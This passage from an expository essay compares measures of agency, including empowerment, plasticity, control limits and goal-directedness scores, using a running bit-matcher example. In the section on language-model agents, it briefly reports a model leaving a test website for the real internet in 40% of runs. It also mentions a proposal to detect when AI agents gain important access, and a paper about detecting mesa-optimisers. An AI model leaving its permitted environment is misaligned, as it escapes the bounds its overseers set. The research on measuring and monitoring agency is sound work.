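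Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows. Someone who can see the lamp whose button switches it between on and off has one bit of empowerment over its next state. Someone who can't tell whether the lamp is on has none, because it is equally likely to end up on or off whether or not they press the button. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, note that, on average, knowing more about the state of the world can raise empowerment but never lower it.

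### Noise in the world and noise in the agent

If the bit-matcher senses its outcome, its empowerment is the capacity of the channel from action to outcome, about 0.71 bits. The perfect copier, the coin-flipper and the matcher that is always wrong all have the same empowerment, because capacity is the most information that any way of choosing actions could transmit, regardless of how the matcher actually chooses. If the actuator erred 11% of the time instead of 5%, they would all have 0.5 bits.

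So noise in the world lowers an agent's empowerment, but noise in the agent itself does not. To other agents, though, that noise is part of the world. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers one's own empowerment. Simulated agents that maximised their empowerment therefore avoided colliding with others, although nobody had explicitly programmed them to.

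Empowerment has an obvious drawback as a measure of agency, because it depends on what a system could do, not on what it does. A robot that never moves has as much empowerment as an identical robot in the same place that uses its motors skilfully. The coin-driven motor has one bit of empowerment if it senses which way its wheels turn, the same as a motor whose driver carefully chooses between left and right. In the same chess position, the program that looks up its moves, the one that searches for them and a player who picks legal moves at random all have the same empowerment. A thermostat with a stuck control circuit keeps its empowerment as long as the heater would still respond to a signal.

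Defenders reply that empowerment was never meant to evaluate how a system makes decisions. Klyubin and colleagues describe it as an agent's potential to change the world, which generally differs from the change the agent actually makes. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is a property of the interface between a body and its environment, and any particular controller may achieve less than the capacity. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly uses the maximising policy to score a situation, not to predict what a person will do in it.

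This reply is reasonable, but it means that empowerment measures an agent's opportunities and not its agency. A system might instead show agency by seeking out states with high empowerment. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolved organisms without a specific goal behave as if they seek such states. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites related studies of people, in which participants in control tasks associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. But agents often have good reasons to give up options, as when someone locks away their phone to work. Salge and colleagues accept that an empowerment maximiser won't seek a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment.

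The choice of sensors causes another problem. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent could sense all its past actions, every sequence of actions would have a distinguishable result. Empowerment would then be the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, wherever the agent was. If a coin-driven motor kept a log of its last hundred turns, and we counted the log as a sensor, the motor would have 100 bits of empowerment even with its wheels off the ground.

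### How much control a bit of information allows

Empowerment leaves out whether an agent uses what it knows. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied this by comparing controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. The controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits of uncertainty from the system. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

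uncertainty removed ≤ (most that a blind controller could remove) + I(X;C).

Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one further bit of uncertainty.

For example, a controller can either flip or leave alone a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. If it acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off, so the controller removes no uncertainty. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If its reading is wrong 11% of the time, it gains only 0.5 bits, and the switch ends up off 89% of the time, with 0.5 bits of uncertainty left. In the last two cases, the controller removes exactly as much uncertainty as the limit allows.

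Some actions remove uncertainty without using any information. A spring that pulls a door shut makes the door's position certain, whatever it was before. An orderly result therefore isn't evidence that something observed and responded. But if a system removes more uncertainty than any blind controller could, the limit sets a minimum on the information it must have gathered. Touchette and Lloyd show that a blind controller gains nothing by randomising, because the best single action removes at least as much uncertainty as any random mixture of actions.

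Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of information. If every available action at least doubles the range of positions the system might be in, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to keep its uncertainty from growing.

The same reasoning gives a score that distinguishes the versions of the bit-matcher. Here the controlled quantity is whether the outcome matches the world. With a blind controller, a match and a mismatch are equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains. The matcher that errs 11% of the time produces a mismatch in about 15% of rounds. This leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty, so the matcher removes 0.39 bits.

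| Error rate e | Information the action carries about the world | Uncertainty removed | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |

The matcher removes less uncertainty than it has information, except when both are zero, because the actuator's errors add some back. Like mutual information, this score is the same for the matcher that is always wrong and the perfect copier. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

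The proof covers a single act of control. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd compare this case to the theory of channels without memory. They leave memory, learning and adaptation in controllers for later work. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that others have extended the analysis to more general measures of cost.

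### Influence in the opposite direction

A machine whose inputs can't affect what it does probably isn't an agent, however much it can affect the world. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore propose a second quantity, plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. If Xᵢ is the latest observation before action Aᵢ, the plasticity over n steps is

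Σ I(X₁,…,Xᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁,…,Aᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps. Each term is the information that the observations so far carry about the next action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal. This is called directed information, and it differs from ordinary mutual information in counting influence in only one direction. One can calculate it for a particular environment, or take the maximum over a set of environments to find how far the agent could be influenced.

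Empowerment has the same form as plasticity, but with actions and observations swapped. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues prove that there is a tradeoff between plasticity and empowerment. For a given agent and environment, the two quantities over the same period add up to the total information that actions and observations share, which can't exceed the entropy of either. If there are only two possible actions, the sum is at most one bit per step. They illustrate the tradeoff with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls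 the light completely. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

The theorem is about the influence an agent actually has, with its own way of choosing actions, and not about the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. The bit-matcher shows the difference. Suppose it observes both the world bit and its outcome:

| Error rate e | Plasticity per round | Actual empowerment per round | Sum |
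|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |

The perfect copier reaches the limit of one bit. The theorem would fail if it used potential empowerment instead, because the copier's is 0.71 bits and the sum would be 1.71 bits. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent that responds fully to the world must be unable to change it. The limit also applies only within one period, so an agent can learn first and later act on what it has learned.

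Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. With actual empowerment, this rule excludes both the perfect copier and the coin-flipper but includes every matcher with an error rate between 0 and 0.5. Plasticity and empowerment are equal, at about 0.4 bits each, when the matcher errs about 15% of the time. Of the proposals so far, this one most clearly favours an intermediate amount of randomness. But the copier fails for the same questionable reason that it failed Hafez and colleagues' effect condition.

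The rule has two other awkward consequences. Because the definitions are symmetric, any agent's environment is also an agent. If a thermostat counts as an agent, so does the room. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its observations could not have been different. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring how observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs might avoid this, since even a deterministic world can surprise an agent that forgets. They leave a full analysis of the rule to later work.

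### Agency as curiosity plus empowerment

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* defines an agent as a system that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. The paper aims to detect mesa-optimisers, parts of a trained AI system that pursue objectives of their own. According to the paper, agency arises in a system that minimises

α · L(curiosity) + β · L(empowerment) + γ · L(mesa),

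where α, β and γ are weights. The curiosity term is the system's average surprise at events. The empowerment term is n-step empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. The last term covers behaviour that affects neither of the others.

The formula doesn't match the attractive idea behind it, which is that curiosity pushes the system towards the unknown and empowerment pushes it to turn what it finds into something it can control. A system that minimises a sum containing its empowerment will try to become powerless unless β is negative, and the paper doesn't state that it is. The paper also describes curiosity as seeking out situations that the system predicts badly, but minimising surprise would make the system avoid them. Reversing both signs would fix both problems, but a system that seeks surprise could then spend its time watching random static, which it will never learn to predict.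 The formula also doesn't require a balance between the two terms, because a system can do well on the sum by doing very well on one of them.

The bit-matcher shows another weakness. The world bits are fair and independent, so even an ideal predictor has one bit of surprise about each. Empowerment is 0.71 bits at every error rate. If curiosity is about the world bits, the first two terms are therefore the same for the copier, the coin-flipper and the matcher that is always wrong, whatever the weights.

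The paper proposes grading agency by the distance between two reward functions, one that would produce the system's behaviour and one that corresponds to the ideal agent. It measures this distance with an existing method that ignores differences that don't affect which behaviour is best. This would at least take the system's own behaviour into account. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the paper doesn't calculate the distance for any system.

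The paper's one sound derivation concerns how rare agentic functions are. Suppose a function assigns a number between 0 and M to each of n inputs. The fraction of all such functions that stay within ε of the ideal one is at most about (2ε/M)ⁿ. With M = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 10, that is about one in ten million. But the same calculation applies to any target function, including one that describes a rock, so this rarity is not specific to agency.

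The paper also claims that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when people train large models. This relies on the agency function being smooth and convex, so that training can easily find its minimum. The paper's argument covers only smoothness, although it says it has shown convexity. Even the argument for smoothness has a gap, because empowerment includes a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have a sharp corner, as the larger of x and −x does at zero. The theorem it cites is about a different operation, which measures how much a function varies around each point. The paper then estimates that a 20-layer network with ten billion parameters could approximate the function to within 10⁻³⁶⁰. This estimate treats a lower bound on the network's size as exact, and it doesn't show that training would find such an approximation.

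The paper reports no experiments. It supports its definition by assigning six common instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. These categories are so broad that it is hard to think of a goal that would not fit. The paper also borrows the argument that an agent's history must be incompressible, but a record of coin flips also meets this condition. The paper concedes that its definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

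### Estimates for language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures a version of empowerment in AI systems that browse websites and use software tools. The aim was to evaluate such agents without writing a separate test for every task. The measure, effective empowerment, is the information an action carries about a later state given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It is calculated from the agent's actual choices, without maximizing over the ways it could choose.

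This is hard to calculate from text because many different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore turn each description into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They train a program to pick out the real later state from a set that includes states from other runs, once with the agent's action as input and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds about the later state. In simple text games where they could also calculate the value directly, the estimates and the direct calculations had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. When they stopped the models from reasoning in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

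They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four types of site, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. That was better than the correlation for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but 16 cases are too few to rule out chance.

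In another experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an AI system gains access to something important, without listing every case beforehand.

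A model can influence what it sees in ways that don't help with its task. On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment but did badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. In simulated customer service for a shop, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. All the models failed at least 93% of these tasks. In the airline version, where they did better, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits.

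Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's actions given the state. For the bit-matcher it equals the actual empowerment in Abel and colleagues' theorem, so it again favours the coin-flipper. Song and colleagues' experiments partly avoid this problem because the agents had many different goals and the recorded state didn't include them. An agent that always pursued a given goal in the same way could still act differently in the same recorded state when its goal changed, and so get a high score.

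Varying the goal would help the perfect copier in the same way. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round whether the matcher is instructed to output the world bit or its opposite. If the state leaves out the instruction, a matcher that always follows it has an effective empowerment of 0.71 bits, but the coin-flipper still has 0.71 bits too. Measuring how much information the outcome carries about the instruction when the world bit is known would separate them. This is 0.71 bits for the matcher that always follows the instruction, 0.39 bits for one that errs 11% of the time, and zero for the coin-flipper. A matcher that always did the opposite of its instruction would still score 0.71 bits.

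## Agency as behaviour best explained by a goal

People can check outcomes against instructions only if they know what a system is supposed to do. More often, they see the behaviour and have to guess the goal. One strategy is what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is to assume that a system has beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent with them would do, and predict that the system will do it. In Philosophy Now, Dennett writes that one can take this stance towards a person, an animal, a thermostat that "wants" to maintain a certain temperature, or a computer that "knows" the rules of chess. The main alternative is the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

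The intentional stance can predict behaviour without the physical details. If a friend wants to catch the noon train, they will probably be on the platform at noon, whether they walk or cycle and whichever streets they take. Dennett, in *True Believers*, says such patterns hold despite variations that "might as well be considered random". This supports the intuition, opposite to Chvykov's, that the more of an agent something is, the better its goals predict what it does. Mistakes would then count against agency, because the goal doesn't predict them.

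An observer can read goals into almost anything, so it helps to have a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, treats a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody has found it. Geometry Matters illustrates this with six chequerboard images of 65 kilobytes each, with increasing noise. The clean image compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all. On this view, a pattern can fade gradually, and the same could be true of a goal.

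### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device explanation of a system is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent explanation consists of a goal and an error rate, and predicts that the system will take one of the best actions for that goal except when it errs. Let D be the probability that the device explanations gave to the observed actions, averaged over all such explanations, and let G be the same average for the agent explanations. For an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

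P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered only four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The device explanations let each move depend on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. These two factors gave 24 possible situations, and with four possible moves in each, there were about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules without randomness. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode each path under the device explanation (−log₂ D) and the goal explanation (−log₂ G).

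| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 bits | 54 bits | Device |
| Turning at every wall | 29 bits | 66 bits | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits | Agent |
| A long detour to a balloon | 121 bits | 104 bits | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 93 bits | 44 bits | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 204 bits | 208 bits | Device, slightly |

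The detour took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a goal still explained the path better than no goal did. Mistakes therefore don't rule out agency here, although each one weakens the evidence for it. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent explanation would have needed 133 bits, more than the explanation without a goal.

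The random path shows that this probability doesn't measure how much agency a system has. Guessing each of the 100 moves would take 200 bits, and both explanations took more. The random walker still has an 8% probability of being an agent, compared with less than one in ten million for the triangle that turned at walls. Its probability is higher only because the device explanation is nearly as bad as the agent one.

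### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. The paper treats goal-directedness as one key aspect of agency. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), requires predicting what a system with a given goal would do, including a system that pursues the goal badly. For each average level of success, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success.

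For a single decision, let u(a,s) be the expected utility of action a in situation s. The predicted probability of a is then

π(a|s) = exp(β·u(a,s)) / Σ exp(β·u(b,s)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β says how strongly the system favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a very large β makes it almost always choose the best action. If there are n actions, then

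MEG = max E[log₂ π(a|s) + log₂ n],

where E is the average over what the system actually does and the maximum is over β. For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, when it could go left or right, scores 0.28 bits. One that always goes towards the cheese scores one bit.

For the bit-matcher, suppose the goal is for the outcome to match the world bit. The score follows in three steps:

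1. Changing β lets the model predict a correct action with any probability q between 0 and 1.
2. The average log-probability of the matcher's actions is (1 − e) log₂ q + e log₂(1 − q). This is largest when q = 1 − e, where it equals −h(e).
3. Guessing at random gives −1, so the MEG is 1 − h(e).

The score is therefore 1 bit for the perfect copier, 0.5 bits at an error rate of 0.11, and 0 bits for the coin-flipper. In any system, randomness can only lower the highest possible score. Even someone who knows the exact probabilities of an action can't remove the uncertainty that randomness leaves, so MEG for a single decision can't exceed log₂ n − H(action | situation). If agency is what MEG measures, it doesn't peak at an intermediate amount of randomness.

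In the bit-matcher, MEG equals the information that the action carries about the world, but the two quantities can differ. If a matcher always outputs 1, its action carries no information about the world, yet its MEG is one bit for the goal of making the outcome 1.

MEG also doesn't measure how much the system can achieve. If the actuator erred 49.9% of the time, the perfect copier could hardly affect whether the outcome matched, but its MEG would still be one bit. At exactly 50%, its MEG would drop to zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence, but any influence, however small, makes a nonzero score possible.

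A matcher that is always wrong also scores one bit, because the same formula with a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident. They also suggest that systems that do worse than chance could get a negative score.

A later measure has such a sign built in and also separates effort from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how far a system outperforms random choice with how far it would do so if it used its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. If every bit-matcher is capable of copying perfectly, the score is 1 − 2e:

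| Error rate e | MEG, 1 − h(e) | Use of capability, 1 − 2e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 1 bit | −1 |

But if the second matcher's 11% error rate is the lowest its poor sensor allows, its score is 1 rather than 0.78, while its MEG stays at 0.5 bits. This difference matters for AI systems because MEG can't distinguish a model that pursues a goal less strongly from one for which the goal is harder to reach. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model's moves towards a goal became less accurate and more random on larger grids and those with more obstacles.

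MEG seems to depend on the kind of mistakes a policy makes as well as how many. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares on which a simulated walker must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The best policy scored about 55 bits over a whole run. A policy that made a random move 10% of the time scored 3.5 bits for the same goal. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to harmless ones, whereas the random moves were just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else.

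### Short goals and long policies

Algon argued that calling something an agent helps only when its goals are easier to describe than its behaviour. The difference can be measured exactly as the length of the shortest description of the behaviour that doesn't mention a goal, minus the length of the goal's description.

For the perfect matcher, the saving is zero. It could follow only four fixed rules (copy, invert, always 0 and always 1), so specifying that it copies its input takes 2 bits. Specifying the goal of matching the world, as a preferred outcome for each value of the world bit, also takes 2 bits. Random errors at rate e add h(e) bits per round to both descriptions, so the saving is zero at every error rate.

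MEG gives the copier its highest possible score because it compares the goal with random guessing, not with the best rule that leaves goals out. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is closer to Algon's. They call a thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". *Discovering Agents* treats this as a weakness of definitions based on compression, since a system with only a few possible behaviours can never score well on them. Anyone who thinks a copier is barely an agent could equally see it as a strength.

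Suppose a walker on a grid of 10,000 cells always heads for the same cell. A table of arbitrary moves, with one of four directions for each cell, takes 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 bits. Naming the target cell takes only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits. A planner with a map can use the target to work out a move for every cell, so describing the walker by its goal seems to save nearly 20,000 bits.

The size of this saving depends on the grid. Without walls, the walker can reach the target by a short rule that needs no planning, moving east or west to the target's column and then north or south. The rule has to include the target's coordinates and is only slightly longer than the goal. But irregular walls can make every such rule fail, and the walker then needs something like a search for the shortest path.

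A goal can also leave some choices undetermined. On a grid without walls, two moves are equally good from any cell outside the target's row and column, and there are 99 × 99 = 9,801 such cells. If the walker's choice in each of these cells is arbitrary but fixed, a full description of its behaviour needs up to 9,801 more bits, one for each cell.

The figure of 13 bits also assumes that the observer already has the map and the planner. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that a message may be short only because of what the receiver already has. Suppose the planner is a program of 2,000 bits. Describing one walker then takes 2,013 bits, still about a tenth of the table. Describing ten walkers with different targets takes about 2,130 bits, compared with 200,000 for ten tables. The planner is therefore most useful to an observer who describes many agents.

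Orseau and colleagues note that a device description can include a planner that turns goals into actions. With unlimited computing power, describing a system as an agent instead of a device could therefore shorten the description by at most the length of the planner. They suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. However, if the penalty applies to every step of a device explanation but not to the planner in an agent explanation, everything may look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalise goals too, for example by doubling their length. This is a reasonable fix, but the behaviour itself doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

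Describing a policy by its goal saves space when the goal is short and the policy is long, but a policy can be complex without having a short goal. Suppose we fill in a second walker's table by tossing coins. The table is as long as the first walker's, but almost certainly no short goal explains it, because a record of coin tosses almost never has a short description. Someone could invent a goal that rewards exactly the moves in the table, but describing that goal would take as long as listing the moves.

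Algon is right that positing a goal doesn't shorten the description of behaviour that is very simple or has no short description at all. But the best cases for the intentional stance are behaviours that are very complicated to describe without a goal and simple to describe with one, rather than behaviours that are moderately complicated in every respect.

The table of precomputed moves for perfect play in a chess endgame is enormous, but it can be described briefly, because the rules of chess and the goal of winning as fast as possible are enough to generate it. The same short description fits a program that finds its moves by searching, since it makes the same moves. By this measure, precomputed play can count as agency even when it is perfect. Orseau and colleagues say something similar about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Its policy network, which suggests moves without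 searching ahead, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win at the game of go" is a very short description.

A human observer may still be unable to use the goal to predict moves well. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves and only one wins. A perfect planner predicts the program's move with certainty and saves log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A person who can rule out only half the moves saves one bit. For that person, the play is close to what Algon called too complex, even though the goal has a short description. They can predict who will win much better than they can predict the next move.

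### Whether the verdict depends on the observer

The results of all these calculations can depend on which explanations someone chooses to compare. Suppose a bit-matcher has copied 50 zeros and 50 ones without an error. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give a 93% probability that it is an agent if each of the four possible goals has one error rate and the device explanations have separate error rates for zeros and ones. The device explanations are less probable because they have to allow for more possibilities. If the device explanations are instead the four fixed rules with one error rate each, the probability that it is an agent is 50%.

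MEG depends just as much on which goals the observer considers. If the candidate goals concern only the outcome, and not whether it matches the world, the perfect copier's MEG is zero, because its outcomes are an even mixture of zeros and ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system has the highest possible MEG if the goals can be about its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. They conclude that a system with a low score may still be goal-directed, because the score only indicates a lack of evidence.

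Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem affects every measure of agency. Whether a system meets each of the four conditions in their definition of agency depends on a choice that the observer has to make, and they call a set of such choices a frame:

- **Boundary:** For a person holding a stick, the boundary could include the stick or leave it out. For a learning program, it could include the random number generator or only the last few layers of the network.
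- **Source of action:** Whether an analysis finds that a system originates its actions can depend on which variables the analyst includes.
- **Goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° seems to have the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule that responds to its inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

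The problem of goals is the most serious for the measures in this section. Abel and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. MEG gives this case a score of zero, because it predicts that an indifferent system will act at random. But it doesn't solve the problem for the broken thermostat, which, if it has 16 settings, gets the maximum MEG of log₂ 16 = 4 bits for the goal of choosing 20°. Algon's comparison handles the thermostat better, because "always choose 20°" is at least as short as the goal.

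Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so random wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall into it whatever it does. If the goal is only to get the cheese or to reach the black hole, MEG is zero for every way of behaving. They argue that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed because zero is also the maximum, even though a score of zero bits means that the goal does not help predict the behaviour.

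Their objection about how specific a goal is seems stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. If all three goals lead to the same moves, no measure based on those moves can distinguish them. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, widening the goal in CliffWorld from one square to four reduced the best policy's MEG score for that goal from 55 bits to 27. When a program searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score was about 51 bits, because the walker always went to the nearest goal squares. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was designed for.

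Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that many goals involve other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and predicting their behaviour requires assumptions from game theory. The amount of computation can also grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

A measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. The speed of a train depends on what one measures it against, but everyone who chooses the same reference gets the same answer. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet precisely defined a frame for agency. They suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which follows Dennett's approach. Even this may not single out one frame. Hallgren reports that a feedback model of the slime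 mould predicts it well in stable surroundings, while a model with goals and local decisions better captures its response to new challenges.

### Whether behaviour would change with its consequences

One reply is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* uses this test, which an installed thermostat fails. The paper shows why the test is needed with the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. A method that looks only at behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent, but the rock fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

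The paper applies the test to a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of this change and starts going left is acting because of the consequences.

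A further experiment can separate goals from the means to them. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. MEG can't make this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a goal only through an intermediate step, the system's MEG score is at least as high for that step as for the goal.

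For the bit-matcher, an experimenter could reverse the actuator, so that the outcome is usually the opposite of the action. The perfect copier's match rate would fall from 95% to 5% and stay there, so it fails the test even though its MEG is one bit. The coin-flipper would fail too, because it would match the world 50% of the time before and after the change. But a matcher that switched between copying and inverting after ten mismatches in a row would soon be back at 95%. The number of random errors doesn't decide whether a system passes. The test can also separate the two chess programs, because the search program would find new moves if it received new rules, and the table would not.

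MacDermott and colleagues object that the test in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, the settings that control how other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes these labels but not if it leaves them out. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and the proof that it works assumes that agents always respond optimally to a change.

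A test of adaptation could give a degree instead of a yes or no. In a forum post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much of its performance it recovers, and how many kinds of change it can handle. The matcher that switches would score well on the first two, since it recovers completely in little more than ten rounds. It would score badly on the third, because reversing the actuator is almost the only change it can handle.

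Another reply is to look for goals inside the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) defines a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio between how likely the policy is under a more goal-directed way of generating policies and how likely it is under a less goal-directed one. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the paper also describes classifiers trained to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against looking inside, since their classifier was given only the raw weights of very simple networks and not the networks' activity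 as they processed inputs.

Causal tests reduce the observer's freedom but don't remove it. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits what an agent really wants, for example, the method will identify one of that thing's causes as the goal. The time span matters too. The paper says that a trained AI system whose policy no longer changes generally isn't an agent, but the system together with its training process is. Even the matcher that switches follows a fixed rule of changing over after ten mismatches. If someone rewired its sensor to register every match as a mismatch, it would keep abandoning whichever rule was working.

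## Which measures peak at intermediate randomness, and when randomness helps an agent

Chvykov suggested that agency lies at an intermediate amount of randomness. If that is right, a good measure of agency should peak between the perfect copier and the coin-flipper. The table shows the results for the bit-matcher at error rates of 0, 0.11 and 0.5, and for the kicked switch at kick probabilities of 0, 0.06 and 0.9.

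| Measure | What varies | Values | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the action given the world (also called choice, conflict or surprise) | Errors | 0, 0.5, 1 bit | Up |
| Kolmogorov complexity of 1,000 actions given the world bits | Errors | about 0, 500, 1,000 bits | Up |
| Effect, or actual empowerment | Errors | 0, 0.32, 0.71 bits | Up |
| Information the action carries about the world (equal here to plasticity, semantic information and MEG) | Errors | 1, 0.5, 0 bits | Down |
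| Value of the information for survival | Errors | 45, 35, 0 points | Down |
| Uncertainty removed by control | Errors | 0.71, 0.39, 0 bits | Down |
| Use of capability | Errors | 1, 0.78, 0 | Down |
| Potential empowerment | Errors | 0.71 bits throughout | Flat |
| Bi-predictability | Errors | 0.24 throughout | Flat |
| Self-prediction, A* and A | Errors | 0 bits throughout | Flat |
| Bits saved by describing the goal | Errors | 0 bits throughout | Flat |
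| Control, in the model of intentional action | Errors | 0, 0.24, 0 bits | Peak at e ≈ 0.18 |
| The smaller of plasticity and actual empowerment | Errors | 0, 0.32, 0 bits | Peak at e ≈ 0.15 |
| Self-prediction, A* | Kicks | 0, 0.57, 0 bits | Peak at k ≈ 0.06 |
| Effective information | Kicks | 0.76, 0.60, 0 bits | Down |

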